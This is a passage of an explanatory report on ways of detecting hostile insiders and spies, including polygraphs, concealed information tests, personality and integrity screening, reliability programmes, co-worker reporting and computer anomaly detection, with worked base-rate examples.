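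Deterrence is plausible but harder to measure, because nobody records the people who decided not to apply or not to spy. The National Research Council found no direct evidence of deterrence, but reasoned that any technique should deter people who believe that it usually catches liars and that the penalties are serious. The council said that even an agency that fails few people could deter spies this way, especially if employees don't know how lenient the test is. Belief in the polygraph can also be dangerous, because security officials who share it may relax other precautions once people have passed. Fear of a false accusation may also put off skilled people the agency wants.

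The polygraph could reasonably be useful as one input if there is already some evidence against a person. Suppose other evidence gives an employee a one in ten chance of being a spy. With the optimistic error rates from the earlier example, failing the test would raise this to about 36 percent and passing would lower it to about 3 percent. An investigator could use the result to decide whom to look at first. But this calculation holds only if the test adds new information, and the committee found "essentially no evidence" on whether polygraphs improve predictions made by other methods.

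US agencies have recently used polygraphs to look for people who leak to the press. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security confirmed that it was testing employees over leaks about immigration raids, and the Pentagon announced a leak inquiry that could include polygraphs. In April the FBI said it had begun testing staff. In July *The New York Times* reported that the bureau had asked some senior employees whether they had criticised its director, Kash Patel. In October *The Washington Post* described a draft Pentagon plan for random polygraphs among more than 5,000 staff and contractors. None of these agencies appears to have published how many people failed or how many of those turned out to be leakers.

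A leak inquiry shares some advantages of testing for a specific incident, because the examiner can ask about a particular document. But many people may have had access to it. If one of 50 people leaked it and the agency tests all 50, the same optimistic error rates imply that about eight innocent people will fail, and the leaker will probably fail too. Each person who fails has about a 9 percent chance of being the leaker. Asking employees whether they have criticised the director is closer to general screening, and someone who has done so may never have leaked anything.

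### Testing for hidden knowledge

The concealed information test, which looks for signs that a person recognises something, has a stronger scientific basis. Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, give the example of a stolen gold ring. The examiner shows a suspect earrings, a necklace, the ring, a brooch and a bracelet. The thief should respond most strongly to the ring, because people react involuntarily to something rare that matters to them. An innocent person who knows nothing about the theft has no reason to respond more to the ring than to the other items.

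An innocent person may be nervous, but should be equally nervous about all five items. By chance, they will respond most strongly to the right item one time in five. With four questions about different details, the chance of responding most strongly to the right item every time is 1 in 625. Examiners can therefore estimate the false positive rate from the design of the test, which they can't do with comparison questions. This works only if innocent people haven't learned the details from news reports or the police, and if no item stands out for some other reason.

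In an early experiment by the psychologist Lykken, the concealed information test caught 88 percent of the guilty participants and misjudged none of the innocent ones, according to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites a later analysis of many studies, in which the test on average caught 83 percent of guilty people and flagged 4 percent of innocent people. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index (A) of 0.88 for the test, compared with 0.85 for comparison question tests, but the difference could have been due to chance.

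Field results are less encouraging. Honts and colleagues report that the test has missed many guilty people in real cases, and that investigators seldom have enough suitable details. Police in Japan, the only country that uses it widely, give about 5,000 tests a year, covering about 0.6 percent of the crimes they investigate. Culprits may also fail to notice or remember a detail. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, tested 20 people a week after a mock crime and found stronger skin responses to central details than to peripheral ones. The P300, a brain wave, depended less on how central the detail was.

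The P300 is a change in the brain's electrical activity, recorded by electrodes on the scalp, that begins about a third of a second after a person sees something rare and meaningful. In 2011 John Meixner and Peter Rosenfeld used it to look for knowledge of a planned attack, which is closer to the insider problem than knowledge of a past theft. Twelve volunteers planned a mock terrorist attack on a city, and the researchers tested them and 12 others on its place, method and date. When the researchers knew the plans, they identified all 12 planners and none of the others. When they did not know which details were correct, they identified 10 of the 12 planners and found 20 of the 30 details in those 10 people's plans. These results are impressive, but a test that wrongly flagged one in five innocent people would have about a 7 percent chance of flagging none in a group of 12.

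In 2013, Ewout Meijer and colleagues tried to identify groups' plans by measuring their members' skin conductance. Each of 20 groups of five people planned a mock attack, choosing the country, city and street from lists. The researchers presented the possible countries, then cities in the country that drew the strongest response, then streets in the city that did. They correctly identified the country for 19 groups, the city for 13 and the street for 7. Errors accumulated even though the right answer was always among the choices.

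Eye-tracking may be easier to use because it needs no electrodes. Celniak and colleagues used both an eye-tracker and a polygraph to test 39 people, about half of whom had carried out a mock theft of exam questions. A computer model using eye movements classified 94.9 percent of them correctly. The polygraph figure was 88.2 percent, but this excluded five recordings that the examiner found inconclusive, according to the paper's abstract. Counting those as failures would lower it to 77 percent. The sample was small, and the volunteers' reward for taking part was a laboratory tour and a polygraph test. Brain scans have also had trouble moving beyond the laboratory. In 2012 a US appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a scan-based lie test from a fraud trial, partly because nobody knew its error rate in real life.

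All these recognition tests require an examiner to know or guess the relevant details in advance. An agency that has learned from a defector where a spy met his handler could test a few suspects on the location. In a general screen, the agency doesn't know whether a plan exists or what it involves, so it can't write the questions. Insiders also know many of the details for innocent reasons. For example, a loyal engineer will recognise the most valuable design file as readily as a colleague who means to steal it.

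## Can psychological tests pick out people likely to betray trust?

Polygraph and recognition tests are used to find signs that a person is hiding something they have done or know. Psychological tests measure lasting dispositions, so an employer can use them on people who have nothing to hide yet. Most known spies began spying after they joined their organization, so a personality test might be useful if it could identify the people most likely to do so.

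### Which traits matter, and how much

Psychologists who study insiders most often point to three traits known as the dark triad. Narcissistic people feel entitled to admiration and take criticism badly. Psychopathic people are impulsive and feel little empathy or remorse. Machiavellian people calmly manipulate others for their own gain. Most of the research concerns milder forms of these traits in ordinary workers, not psychiatric diagnoses. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), a PERSEREC study, adds low agreeableness (being cold or unfriendly), poor social skills and a habit of collecting grievances. The critical pathway model includes similar traits among its predispositions.

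Much of the evidence comes from case studies of offenders, with no loyal colleagues for comparison. *Spy the Lie* (Noonan, 2018), a literature review for the US Department of Energy, found no accepted profile of a harmful insider. Researchers can measure the link more precisely for counterproductive work behaviour, deliberate conduct that harms an employer or colleagues, such as theft, bullying or taking very long breaks. Unlike espionage, this behaviour is common enough to study in ordinary workplaces.

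The first three rows of the table come from O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad*, and the other three from Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model*. A correlation of 0 means the trait and the conduct are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. The corrected figure is an estimate of the correlation without measurement error in the questionnaires.

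| Trait | Observed correlation with harmful conduct at work | Corrected correlation | Offenders among the most extreme tenth of scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 0.35 | 0.43 | 14 percent |
| Machiavellianism | 0.20 | 0.25 | 9 percent |
| Psychopathy | 0.06 | 0.07 | 6 percent |
| Low agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.21 | 9 percent |
| Low conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.39 | 13 percent |
| Low honesty-humility (being insincere, unfair or greedy) | 0.35 | 0.42 | 14 percent |

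The last column converts the observed correlations into numbers an employer could use. Suppose 10,000 employees take the test, and the 500 who behave worst count as offenders. The employer examines the 1,000 most extreme scorers. If the trait had nothing to do with conduct, 50 of them (5 percent) would be offenders. For narcissism the number is about 140, assuming both scores and conduct follow a bell curve. The other 860 or so high scorers would not be offenders, and about 360 of the 500 offenders would be outside the group.

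Spies are much rarer. If espionage were an extreme form of the same misconduct, the 1,000 most narcissistic employees in the agency of 10,000 would include four or five of its ten spies. That would help investigators decide where to look first, but more than 99 percent of the group would be loyal. The assumption also favors the test, because someone who spies out of conviction may be considerate to colleagues and follow minor workplace rules.

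Researchers don't agree on which of the three dark traits matters most, so an agency that wanted to screen for just one would get different advice from different reviews. O'Boyle and colleagues found the strongest link for narcissism, but they had only nine studies, and the results varied so much that the true correlation in a given workplace could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.66. They found almost no link for psychopathy. *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) pooled 166 samples and found that psychopathy substantially increased harmful conduct. According to *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026), the effect came mostly from the impulsive, hostile form of psychopathy rather than the cold, calculating one. A patient spy is presumably more like the second type. *Portrait of a Workplace Deviant* (Ellen,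 Alexander and colleagues, 2021) ranked Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but not narcissism, among the best predictors of misconduct against an organisation.

Some of the correlations may also be too high because the same people often report both their personality and their misconduct. Pletzer and colleagues found weaker links for honesty-humility when researchers measured the trait and the conduct at different times, which is closer to what an employer needs. The best predictor in their analysis was a low score on fairness, the tendency to avoid fraud, which is unsurprising when the same people report both their willingness to cheat and their cheating.

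### Integrity tests

Some employers use integrity tests, which are designed to predict dishonesty. Some of these tests contain direct questions about past misconduct and attitudes to theft. For example, applicants may be asked how many employees they think steal from work, on the theory that thieves believe stealing is normal. Other tests predict dishonesty from broader traits such as dependability.

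Reviewers disagree widely about how well the tests work. In *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993) combined 665 results covering more than half a million data points. They estimated a validity, meaning the correlation between the test and the outcome adjusted for measurement problems, of 0.41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance. In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) used 104 studies and estimated a validity of only 0.15 for job performance and 0.32 for counterproductive behaviour.

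Part of the dispute is over who did the research. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a validity of 0.27 for predicting job performance in studies by the tests' publishers, and 0.12 in studies by others. Publishers have an obvious reason to release their best results, but their access to customers' data may also let them run larger or better studies.

The two teams also chose their studies differently. Van Iddekinge's team aimed to include only studies that met professional standards and directly tested how well integrity scales predict individual behaviour. In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), they reported that only about 30 percent of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 review would have qualified. In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) replied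 that the newer review used only part of the available data and included scales that weren't integrity tests. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) pointed out that even the newer review found a meaningful link between integrity tests and misconduct.

For insider risk, the source of the misconduct data matters more than either dispute. The validity for counterproductive behaviour was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but 0.15 when researchers used employers' records and 0.11 when they used other people's reports. Self-reports make the test look better than it is, because a frank employee may admit to stealing on both the test and the later questionnaire, while a careful thief denies it on both. Records make the test look worse than it is, because they leave out everyone who wasn't caught. The true figure is probably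 in between. In the earlier example, a validity of 0.42 would mean that 16 percent of the highest-risk tenth were offenders, and 0.15 would mean 8 percent.

*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a technical report with the same findings as the 1993 article, notes that the tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general, including absence and rule-breaking, better than theft alone. They may predict espionage even less accurately, since it is rarer than theft and has a wider range of motives.

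### Should everyone take a test?

The Pentagon's intelligence office asked PERSEREC whether psychological screening of all Defense Department applicants could prevent insider attacks. Baweja and colleagues reviewed the unclassified research and interviewed nine experts by telephone between December 2018 and April 2019. Eight were clinical psychologists, and all nine came from organisations that use or study psychological screening.

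They concluded that screening everyone would be premature. They considered it well established that some traits raise the risk, but nobody knew which ones mattered most or how high a score should cause concern. Traits such as narcissism and introversion are also common, so using them to predict attacks would flag many innocent people. Introversion seems an especially poor predictor, since Pletzer and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between low extraversion and misconduct.

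All nine experts nevertheless wanted the department to test more people than it did. Baweja and colleagues recommended starting with the posts whose seniority or access carries the highest risk, and using a first assessment to choose a smaller group for a full evaluation. They also recommended evaluating employees later if colleagues or supervisors raised concerns, because a person's risk changes. One expert said that clinical interviews reveal much that background investigations miss. This may well be true, but the experts work in the field that would carry out the tests.

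Testing can also do harm. Staff may resent the scrutiny, and people who fear a bad result may avoid treatment for a manageable mental illness. Since 2017 the US security clearance form has asked about a narrower set of mental health matters, including psychotic and bipolar disorders, two personality disorders, and court-ordered treatment.

Because attacks are so rare, Baweja and colleagues suggested judging any new screening programme by measuring more common kinds of misconduct before and after it is introduced. This would provide better evidence than expert opinion, but they noted that such research is extremely rare and that organisations seldom publish it.

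### Faking a good personality

Most personality tests are questionnaires, and applicants can often guess which answers an employer wants. Baweja and colleagues cite an estimate that 24 to 50 percent of job applicants distort their answers to look better. They add that an infiltrator has an especially strong reason to do so, and that websites offer advice on how to beat the tests.

The usual defence is a validity scale, a set of questions within the test that measures how someone is answering. Some questions describe small faults that nearly everyone has, such as occasionally losing their temper. An applicant who denies almost all of them is probably presenting an idealised picture of themselves. Other scales compare answers to similar questions to find people who contradict themselves or answer at random. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire widely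 used in police hiring, has several such scales.

These scales work moderately well in experiments. In 2002 the psychologists Ruth Baer and Joshua Miller pooled studies in which some participants hid their problems on a version of the MMPI and others answered honestly. The two groups' average scores on the validity scales differed by a little more than one standard deviation, which corresponds to an accuracy index (A) of about 0.8. At that level, a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people will catch only about half of the fakers. The scales were less accurate at detecting fakers who had learned how the scales worked.

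Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs and 3,000 of them fake their answers. The same threshold would flag about 1,450 fakers and 700 honest applicants, so about two-thirds of the people flagged would be fakers. This is far better than the figures for finding spies, because faking is common. But nearly all the fakers are ordinary people who want a job. Even if ten applicants were infiltrators and all ten faked, only about five of them would be among the 2,150 people flagged.

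Some employers use separate questionnaires meant to measure how much people want to look good. Critics argue that these mostly measure conscientiousness and emotional stability, so a scrupulous applicant could fail by truthfully saying that she never breaks rules.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has used validity scales to decide how to follow up with applicants for air traffic control jobs, rather than whom to reject. Applicants took the MMPI, and those with worrying scores went on to a second stage. If their first answers had looked defensive, they might retake the test with a warning to be honest, and a psychologist could then interview them.

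Another approach is to have a clinician describe the applicant's personality instead of asking the applicant to do it. PERSEREC developed a method like this specifically for security risks. Clinicians who tried it at the Department of Energy thought it was useful, but it took at least three hours per person. At that rate, assessing the roughly four million people in DCSA's continuous vetting would occupy about 7,000 clinicians for a year. Applicants can also fake their answers in the interview instead of on a questionnaire, and people are generally poor at spotting lies.

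### Reliability programmes for nuclear weapons

The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program psychologically assesses people who guard or work with nuclear material that could be used in weapons. At the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, applicants meet with a psychologist, take cognitive tests and fill in a questionnaire about psychological problems. The psychologist also considers the demands of the particular job. Employees have a psychological examination every year, which gives the program some chance of noticing someone who changes after joining. The department doesn't appear to publish regular figures on how many people it removes.

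The military's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons, relies more on records and observation than on personality tests. Officials who certify people can see their medical, mental health, police and employment records, and continue to evaluate them after certification. They look for dishonesty, poor judgement, unwillingness to follow rules, and disorders that make someone unstable or unreliable.

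The armed forces removed roughly 3 to 5 percent of certified people each year between 1975 and 1990, according to Pentagon figures collected by the physician Herbert Abrams. Common reasons included drug and alcohol abuse and poor attitude. These removals may well have prevented accidents, but they are weak evidence about whether the programme can find someone who intends to steal or sabotage a weapon.

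No insider is publicly known to have stolen or set off an American nuclear weapon. The reliability programme may have helped, but so may locks, guards and the rule that nobody works on a weapon alone. The programme depends on colleagues reporting one another, and it has missed widespread dishonesty. In 2014 the Air Force suspended more than 90 launch officers in the programme at a Montana missile base over cheating on proficiency tests, including some who had known about the cheating and said nothing.

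### Pathogen laboratories and the Ivins case

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators eventually focused on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and said that he had acted alone.

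No court tested the evidence. Prosecutors relied on a genetic link between the spores in the letters and a flask Ivins kept, on his unusual late hours in the laboratory before the mailings, and on his behaviour during the investigation. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent, and some colleagues doubted he could have made the powder at work unnoticed. More than a hundred other people had access to spores from the flask. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but could not by itself establish where the spores in the letters came from.

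Ivins had a long history of psychological problems. In 2000 he emailed a friend about having paranoid and delusional thoughts. A panel of mostly psychiatrists later studied his sealed medical records with a federal court's permission. Its 2011 report concluded that his history should have kept him from working with anthrax, and that the Army could have discovered much of it if officials had asked for his records.

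If Ivins was guilty, this is the best-known case in which a psychological assessment might have prevented a deadly insider attack. But the panel already knew that the Justice Department considered him the killer, and it was not asked to decide whether he was. Reviewers in that position can easily see warning signs in a troubled man's file. If Ivins was innocent, the same history shows how easily mental illness can make a person look guilty. Either way, the laboratory could have justified keeping him away from anthrax because his delusions made him unreliable, without having to predict that he would kill anyone.

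After his death, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert committee on dangerous biological research, whether laboratories needed a national reliability programme. Scientists who handled the most dangerous pathogens already had to pass an FBI check of criminal, immigration and other records for specific disqualifying facts, such as a serious conviction. A reliability programme could add psychological evaluations, medical reviews and continuous observation.

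The board's 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, advised against a formal national programme. The board found too little evidence that such measures reduce the insider threat to justify the burden on laboratories, and feared they would drive scientists away from vaccine and treatment research. It preferred to strengthen existing checks and encourage laboratory staff to watch for and report worrying behaviour. Such reporting relies on colleagues speaking up, which they often fail to do.

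The government later went further than the board had advised. Rules issued in 2012 require laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, including anthrax, to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterwards. Each institution decides much of the method itself, so one laboratory may interview its scientists about their lives while another mainly checks records and references.

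## Can monitoring at work reveal a hostile insider?

Employers can learn about people already at work from colleagues, who notice what someone says and does, and from computers, which record logins, file access, emails and printing. Both sources are available every day, so they could in principle reveal someone who turned hostile years after passing every entry check.

### What colleagues see and what they report

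*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage at American companies and public bodies between 1996 and 2002. The researchers came from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In 80 percent of cases the saboteur's behaviour had worried someone beforehand, nearly always at work. But this behaviour included lateness, arguments and poor performance, which managers also see in many people who never sabotage anything. Someone else knew of the saboteur's plans or activities in only 31 percent of cases, and co-workers knew in about nine of the 49.

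Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* gives a much higher figure, 85 percent, for a companion study of attacks at financial firms. It describes the sabotage cases as similar, but the 31 percent figure doesn't support that. Fraud more often involves accomplices or others who stand to gain, which may explain part of the gap. These people are unlikely to report it.

Even when colleagues know something, they seldom tell security staff. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) presents evidence on US government staff. In 864 cases where someone lost a clearance, co-workers supplied about 1 percent of the damaging information. Supervisors supplied 13 percent in military cases and 4 or 5 percent in civilian and contractor cases. In a separate sample of 4,721 reinvestigations, investigators who questioned co-workers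 learned something relevant in 1 to 3 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 29 percent when they questioned a former spouse. The reinvestigations are weaker evidence that co-workers stay silent, because most of the people under review probably had nothing to hide, whereas everyone who lost a clearance had a serious problem. Even in those cases, co-workers may not have known about the problem.

A 1992 federal survey of 13,432 employees comes closer to measuring how often people report, because it covered both what they had seen and what they had done about it. Of those who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit, 35 percent said they had reported it. Of those who had seen bribes or kickbacks, 78 percent said they had reported them, but there were only 23 people in this group. About two-fifths of the people who reported wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation or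 threats of it.

People may exaggerate their own diligence in a survey. In 2020 psychologists at MITRE, a research organisation, tested what employees actually do. According to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, they sent 300 randomly chosen employees of one company three LinkedIn messages from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary, each more blatant than the last. No more than 39 percent reported them. Some of the others may have dismissed the messages as spam. But it is easier to report a stranger than a friend, so the reporting rate for colleagues could well be lower.

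Colleagues also have to recognise that what they see matters. Jerry Whitworth belonged to the spy ring run by the Navy radioman John Walker. His colleagues saw him copying a sensitive communications line without permission, noticed classified papers in his locker and knew he took such material home, but they assumed he was keeping up with his work. In contrast, a co-worker's report led to the arrest of Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel. The co-worker had seen him carry a package of Top Secret material out of the building on a Friday afternoon and get into a car with his wife. By then, Pollard's supervisor already distrusted him because he had lied and was requesting unusual numbers of Top Secret documents.

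Employees told Wood and Marshall-Mies that they feared reporting a colleague would harm the colleague or themselves, and that they weren't sure what the rules required. Two scholars who reviewed the research for the project disagreed about how much employers can increase reporting. Theodore Sarbin argued that people learn from childhood not to inform on their peers, and that directives will overcome this only for flagrant breaches of security. Robert Giacalone also expected little reporting, but thought that clearer rules, training and protection for those who report could increase it slightly. Some experts PERSEREC (2019) interviewed wanted to hold staff accountable for failing to report concerns.

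Nobody seems to have shown that any of these measures catches more hostile insiders. Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025), who interviewed staff from 16 financial organisations, say there is little evidence on the use and value of co-worker reporting. An employer that encourages more reports will also receive more mistaken and malicious ones.

### From a baseline to an alert

Computer monitoring usually relies on anomaly detection, in which software estimates normal activity and flags departures from it. This monitoring doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report concerns.

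Suppose an engineer normally copies about 20 files a day to a removable drive. Monitoring software turns her activity into daily counts and ratios, such as files copied, attachments sent and computers used. It builds a baseline from her past months, or from a peer group such as the other engineers on her team. One Sunday evening she copies 900 files, and the software scores that day by how far it departs from the baseline. If the score passes a threshold, an analyst receives an alert and tries to find out why she copied the files.

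Each baseline produces its own false alarms. The engineer will look suspicious compared with her own past in her first week on a new project. A comparison with her peers will flag her every day if she is the only one whose job involves moving files between sites. Comparing her with everyone else on the same day avoids alarms about a company-wide deadline, but it can hide someone who steals files while everyone is busy. None of these baselines works well against a person who was already stealing when the software recorded her habits, or who takes a few more files each week.

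Most systems use many measures together, because a combination can be rare even when each part is common. Many people work late and many print long documents, but few print long documents at midnight from a colleague's computer. More measures also give innocent people more ways to look odd. If software compared each day with the previous 60 on 100 unrelated measures, an ordinary employee would set a personal record on at least one of them about four days in five. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the software still couldn't raise an alert for every record.

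The threshold for an alert therefore has to be strict, and even a very low false alarm rate adds up when software checks everyone every day. In a company of 5,000 staff, a rate of 0.1 percent per person per day produces five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 in a 250-day working year. An analyst who spent two hours on each would need 2,500 hours, more than a full working year. If the false alarms fell at random, about 1,100 innocent employees would trigger at least one during the year.

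Now suppose that one employee steals files on ten days of the year and the software flags half of those days. The analyst receives 1,255 alerts, of which five are true. On average, she will close about 200 alerts as harmless before the first true one arrives, and by then she may expect every alert to be harmless.

The company could ask her to investigate only people who trigger two alerts in the same week. This would cut the 1,250 to two or three cases a year if false alarms were independent from day to day, but they aren't. The engineer's new project will make her look unusual on both Monday and Tuesday, just as a nervous but innocent person may fail one polygraph after another.

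### Putting the two sources together

An insider-threat team reviews alerts and colleagues' reports together. Since 2011, a presidential order has required US agencies with classified networks to run insider-threat programmes, and many companies now have their own. A team usually includes security, personnel, legal and IT staff, because an employee's leave record may explain an odd login.

Allen, Parsons and colleagues, in *Examining Best Practices in Threat Assessment from an Insider Threat Perspective*, describe referrals between staff who monitor the network and threat assessors, who normally deal with possible violence. The monitoring staff can pass on a worrying case, and the assessors can ask for closer monitoring of someone with a grievance and the technical skill to act on it.

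In the engineer's case, the team would ask whether her project was ending, whether her manager had requested a backup and whether she had just resigned. Such information can greatly reduce the number of alerts to investigate. If 5 percent of staff are about to leave and they trigger false alarms as often as anyone else, investigating only their alerts would cut false alerts from 1,250 a year to about 63. But people who are leaving often copy personal files and examples of their work, so their false alarm rate is probably higher. The team would also miss every hostile employee who planned to stay, as long-term spies usually do.

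The two sources can also bias each other. A manager who hears that software has flagged the engineer may then remember that she has seemed distant lately. The manager's view will be more useful if the team asks for it before mentioning the alert.

### Tests on imaginary companies

Real monitoring data are private and contain few known hostile insiders, so many researchers use synthetic datasets created by CERT. A program generates the logins, emails, web visits and file copies of an imaginary company, and the designers add employees who follow hostile scripts. One widely used version covers 1,000 employees, 70 of them hostile, over about 17 months. In one of its scripts, an employee who has never worked late or used a removable drive begins to do both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company.

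Detectors do very well on these data. In 2020, Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood reported catching up to 85 percent of the hostile employees with a false positive rate of 0.78 percent. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would get 39 false alarms from checking everyone once, but nearly 10,000 a year from checking everyone every working day.

A detector that scores well on CERT's data may not work as well in a real company. In the version with 70 hostile employees, 7 percent of the staff are hostile, a far larger share than any employer should expect. The hostile employees in the training and test data follow the same few scripts, so a detector can learn those scripts instead of anything general about theft. The loyal employees in the data are also simpler than real ones, who cover for sick colleagues, change jobs, and copy all their files when their laptop starts to fail.

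In 2025, Yu and colleagues used language models to simulate the staff of three organisations, which produced more varied records than those in the CERT dataset. Existing detectors had an average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, of 0.83 on the new records, compared with 0.99 on CERT's. Both datasets are synthetic, so detectors could do even worse on real staff.

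### Real employees with invented crimes

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a more realistic test in its Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) programme. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues used the records of about 5,500 people at a real company, who together produced some 5.5 million actions a day. A separate team led by CERT wrote fictional crimes based on real cases and inserted the actions into the records of real employees with suitable jobs. The researchers received the answers only after submitting their results. About 0.2 percent of the people had hostile acts inserted into their records in a given month, and only 0.08 percent of the user-days (one person's activity on one day) contained such acts.

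The researchers tried more than 100 measures and several ways of comparing them, and got the best results by ranking each day against the same person's other days. Their best accuracy index (A) was 0.979. The median for the polygraph was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies.

The next table applies that figure to the company of 5,000 with one thief active on ten days a year. It uses the same simple model of scores as the earlier polygraph example and assumes that false alarms occur at random.

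| False alarm rate per person per day | False alerts in a year | Innocent staff flagged at least once | Hostile days flagged, out of ten | True share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 12,500 | about 4,600 | 7 | 0.06 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1,250 | about 1,100 | 4 | 0.3 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 125 | about 120 | 2 | 1.6 percent |

An analyst could check the 125 alerts a year in the last row, and catching a thief on two days out of ten may be enough, but the simple model probably overstates performance at such strict thresholds. Senator and colleagues reported that hostile user-days were 65 times as common in their top 50 as in the data as a whole. The average rate was 0.08 percent, so two or three of the top 50 were hostile. If hostile days had been ten times rarer, as they might easily be in a real company, the same 65-fold ratio would have put one hostile day on about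 every fourth list of 50.

In 2017, Goldberg, Young and colleagues published a later study from the programme, *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, covering 16 months of data and 54 inserted crimes based on 28 scenarios. They combined the scores of many detectors into a single ranking, which came within 5 percent of the best single detector. The researchers could identify that detector only after they had the answers, whereas a real team doesn't know in advance which crime to look for. The combined ranking also did better than detectors designed for particular crimes, such as sabotage.

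ADAMS is the strongest evidence that anomaly detection can work on real staff, but it doesn't establish how often the system raises false alarms. Goldberg and colleagues point out that nobody knew whether any of the real employees were hostile, so they could measure only how well the system found the inserted crimes. Each of those crimes had to fit within a calendar month. CERT had found that two-thirds of known insider schemes develop in less than a month, but a patient spy can spread the same activity over years. The inserted crimes were scripted, so the test didn't include anyone who watched the detectors and changed tactics in response.

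### Provoking a response

Anomaly detection can flag a hostile employee only after they do something unusual. In the late 2010s IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, tried to prompt such people to reveal themselves through a programme called Scientific Advances to Continuous Insider Threat Evaluation (SCITE). Researchers designed "active indicators", prompts that hostile and ordinary users should respond to differently. For example, the system might show staff a notice suggesting that someone may be monitoring certain kinds of file search. An analyst with a legitimate reason to search would probably ignore it, while a spy might abruptly stop. In another part of the programme, researchers tried to forecast how accurate an organisation's whole detection system would be when data were incomplete.

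Like the strategic use of evidence in interviews, this idea relies on the organisation creating a situation in which guilty and innocent people should behave differently. It may also give results sooner than waiting for a theft. But a conscientious employee might stop searching because she thinks she has broken a rule, and a trained spy might deliberately carry on. IARPA doesn't appear to have published sensitivity and false positive rates for the programme as a whole. Volunteers can play hostile roles in experiments, but they have less to fear from discovery than a spy does.

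When spies are rare, this method would also flag mostly loyal staff. If a prompt drew the suspicious response from 70 percent of spies and 5 percent of loyal staff, the earlier agency of 10,000 with ten spies would flag seven spies and about 500 innocent people. Decoy files are a simpler version of the idea and may produce fewer false alarms. A security team can create a file that has a tempting name but that nobody needs for work, and investigate anyone who opens it. Employees will still sometimes open it out of curiosity or by mistake, and it will not catch a spy who steals only the files he works with.

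### Grievance and loyalty in messages

Saboteurs often have grievances, so some employers use software to look for anger or disengagement in staff messages. A 2013 experiment by Taylor and colleagues suggests that spying may also affect how people write. Fifty-four participants spent six hours exchanging emails in a simulated investigation, and the researchers secretly offered about a quarter of them an incentive to pass information to an outsider. Those participants began to write more about themselves and more negatively, and their language grew less like their teammates'. These were average differences between small groups over a single day. A person who has spied for years may have gone back to writing normally, and someone going through a divorce might show the same changes as a spy.

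The sabotage cases suggest a more basic problem, which is that few saboteurs put their grievances in email. In 58 percent of the cases, the saboteur had told someone about negative feelings, grievances or a wish to cause harm. Of those saboteurs, 92 percent did so aloud and only 12 percent by email, so software that caught every such email would have found the grievance in about 7 percent of all the cases. The share would probably be higher today if the software also read chat messages, because staff now write far more of their complaints there than they did in 2002.

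Loyal employees complain too. If one in ten people at an employer with 5,000 staff wrote something bitter about management in a year, treating bitterness as a warning sign would give the employer 500 people to assess. One ADAMS detector tried to reduce that number by looking for angry outbursts that coincided with changes in the person's other activity. This makes more sense than scoring mood alone, but someone who has just missed a promotion may well become angry and change how they work without planning anything hostile.

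A change of loyalty should be harder to detect than anger, because anyone who has decided to help another country has a strong reason not to mention it on an employer's network. Jack Teixeira wrote about the classified documents he was leaking, but he did so in a private chat group of friends, which his employer did not monitor.

Language models can follow context better than older programs that counted angry words, and researchers have begun using them to read activity logs and explain which events look suspicious. Published tests of these detectors rely mainly on synthetic data, including CERT's. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a review for nuclear facilities, attributes this to the small number of known incidents. Researchers therefore have to use substitute measures of performance, which may not carry over to real workplaces.

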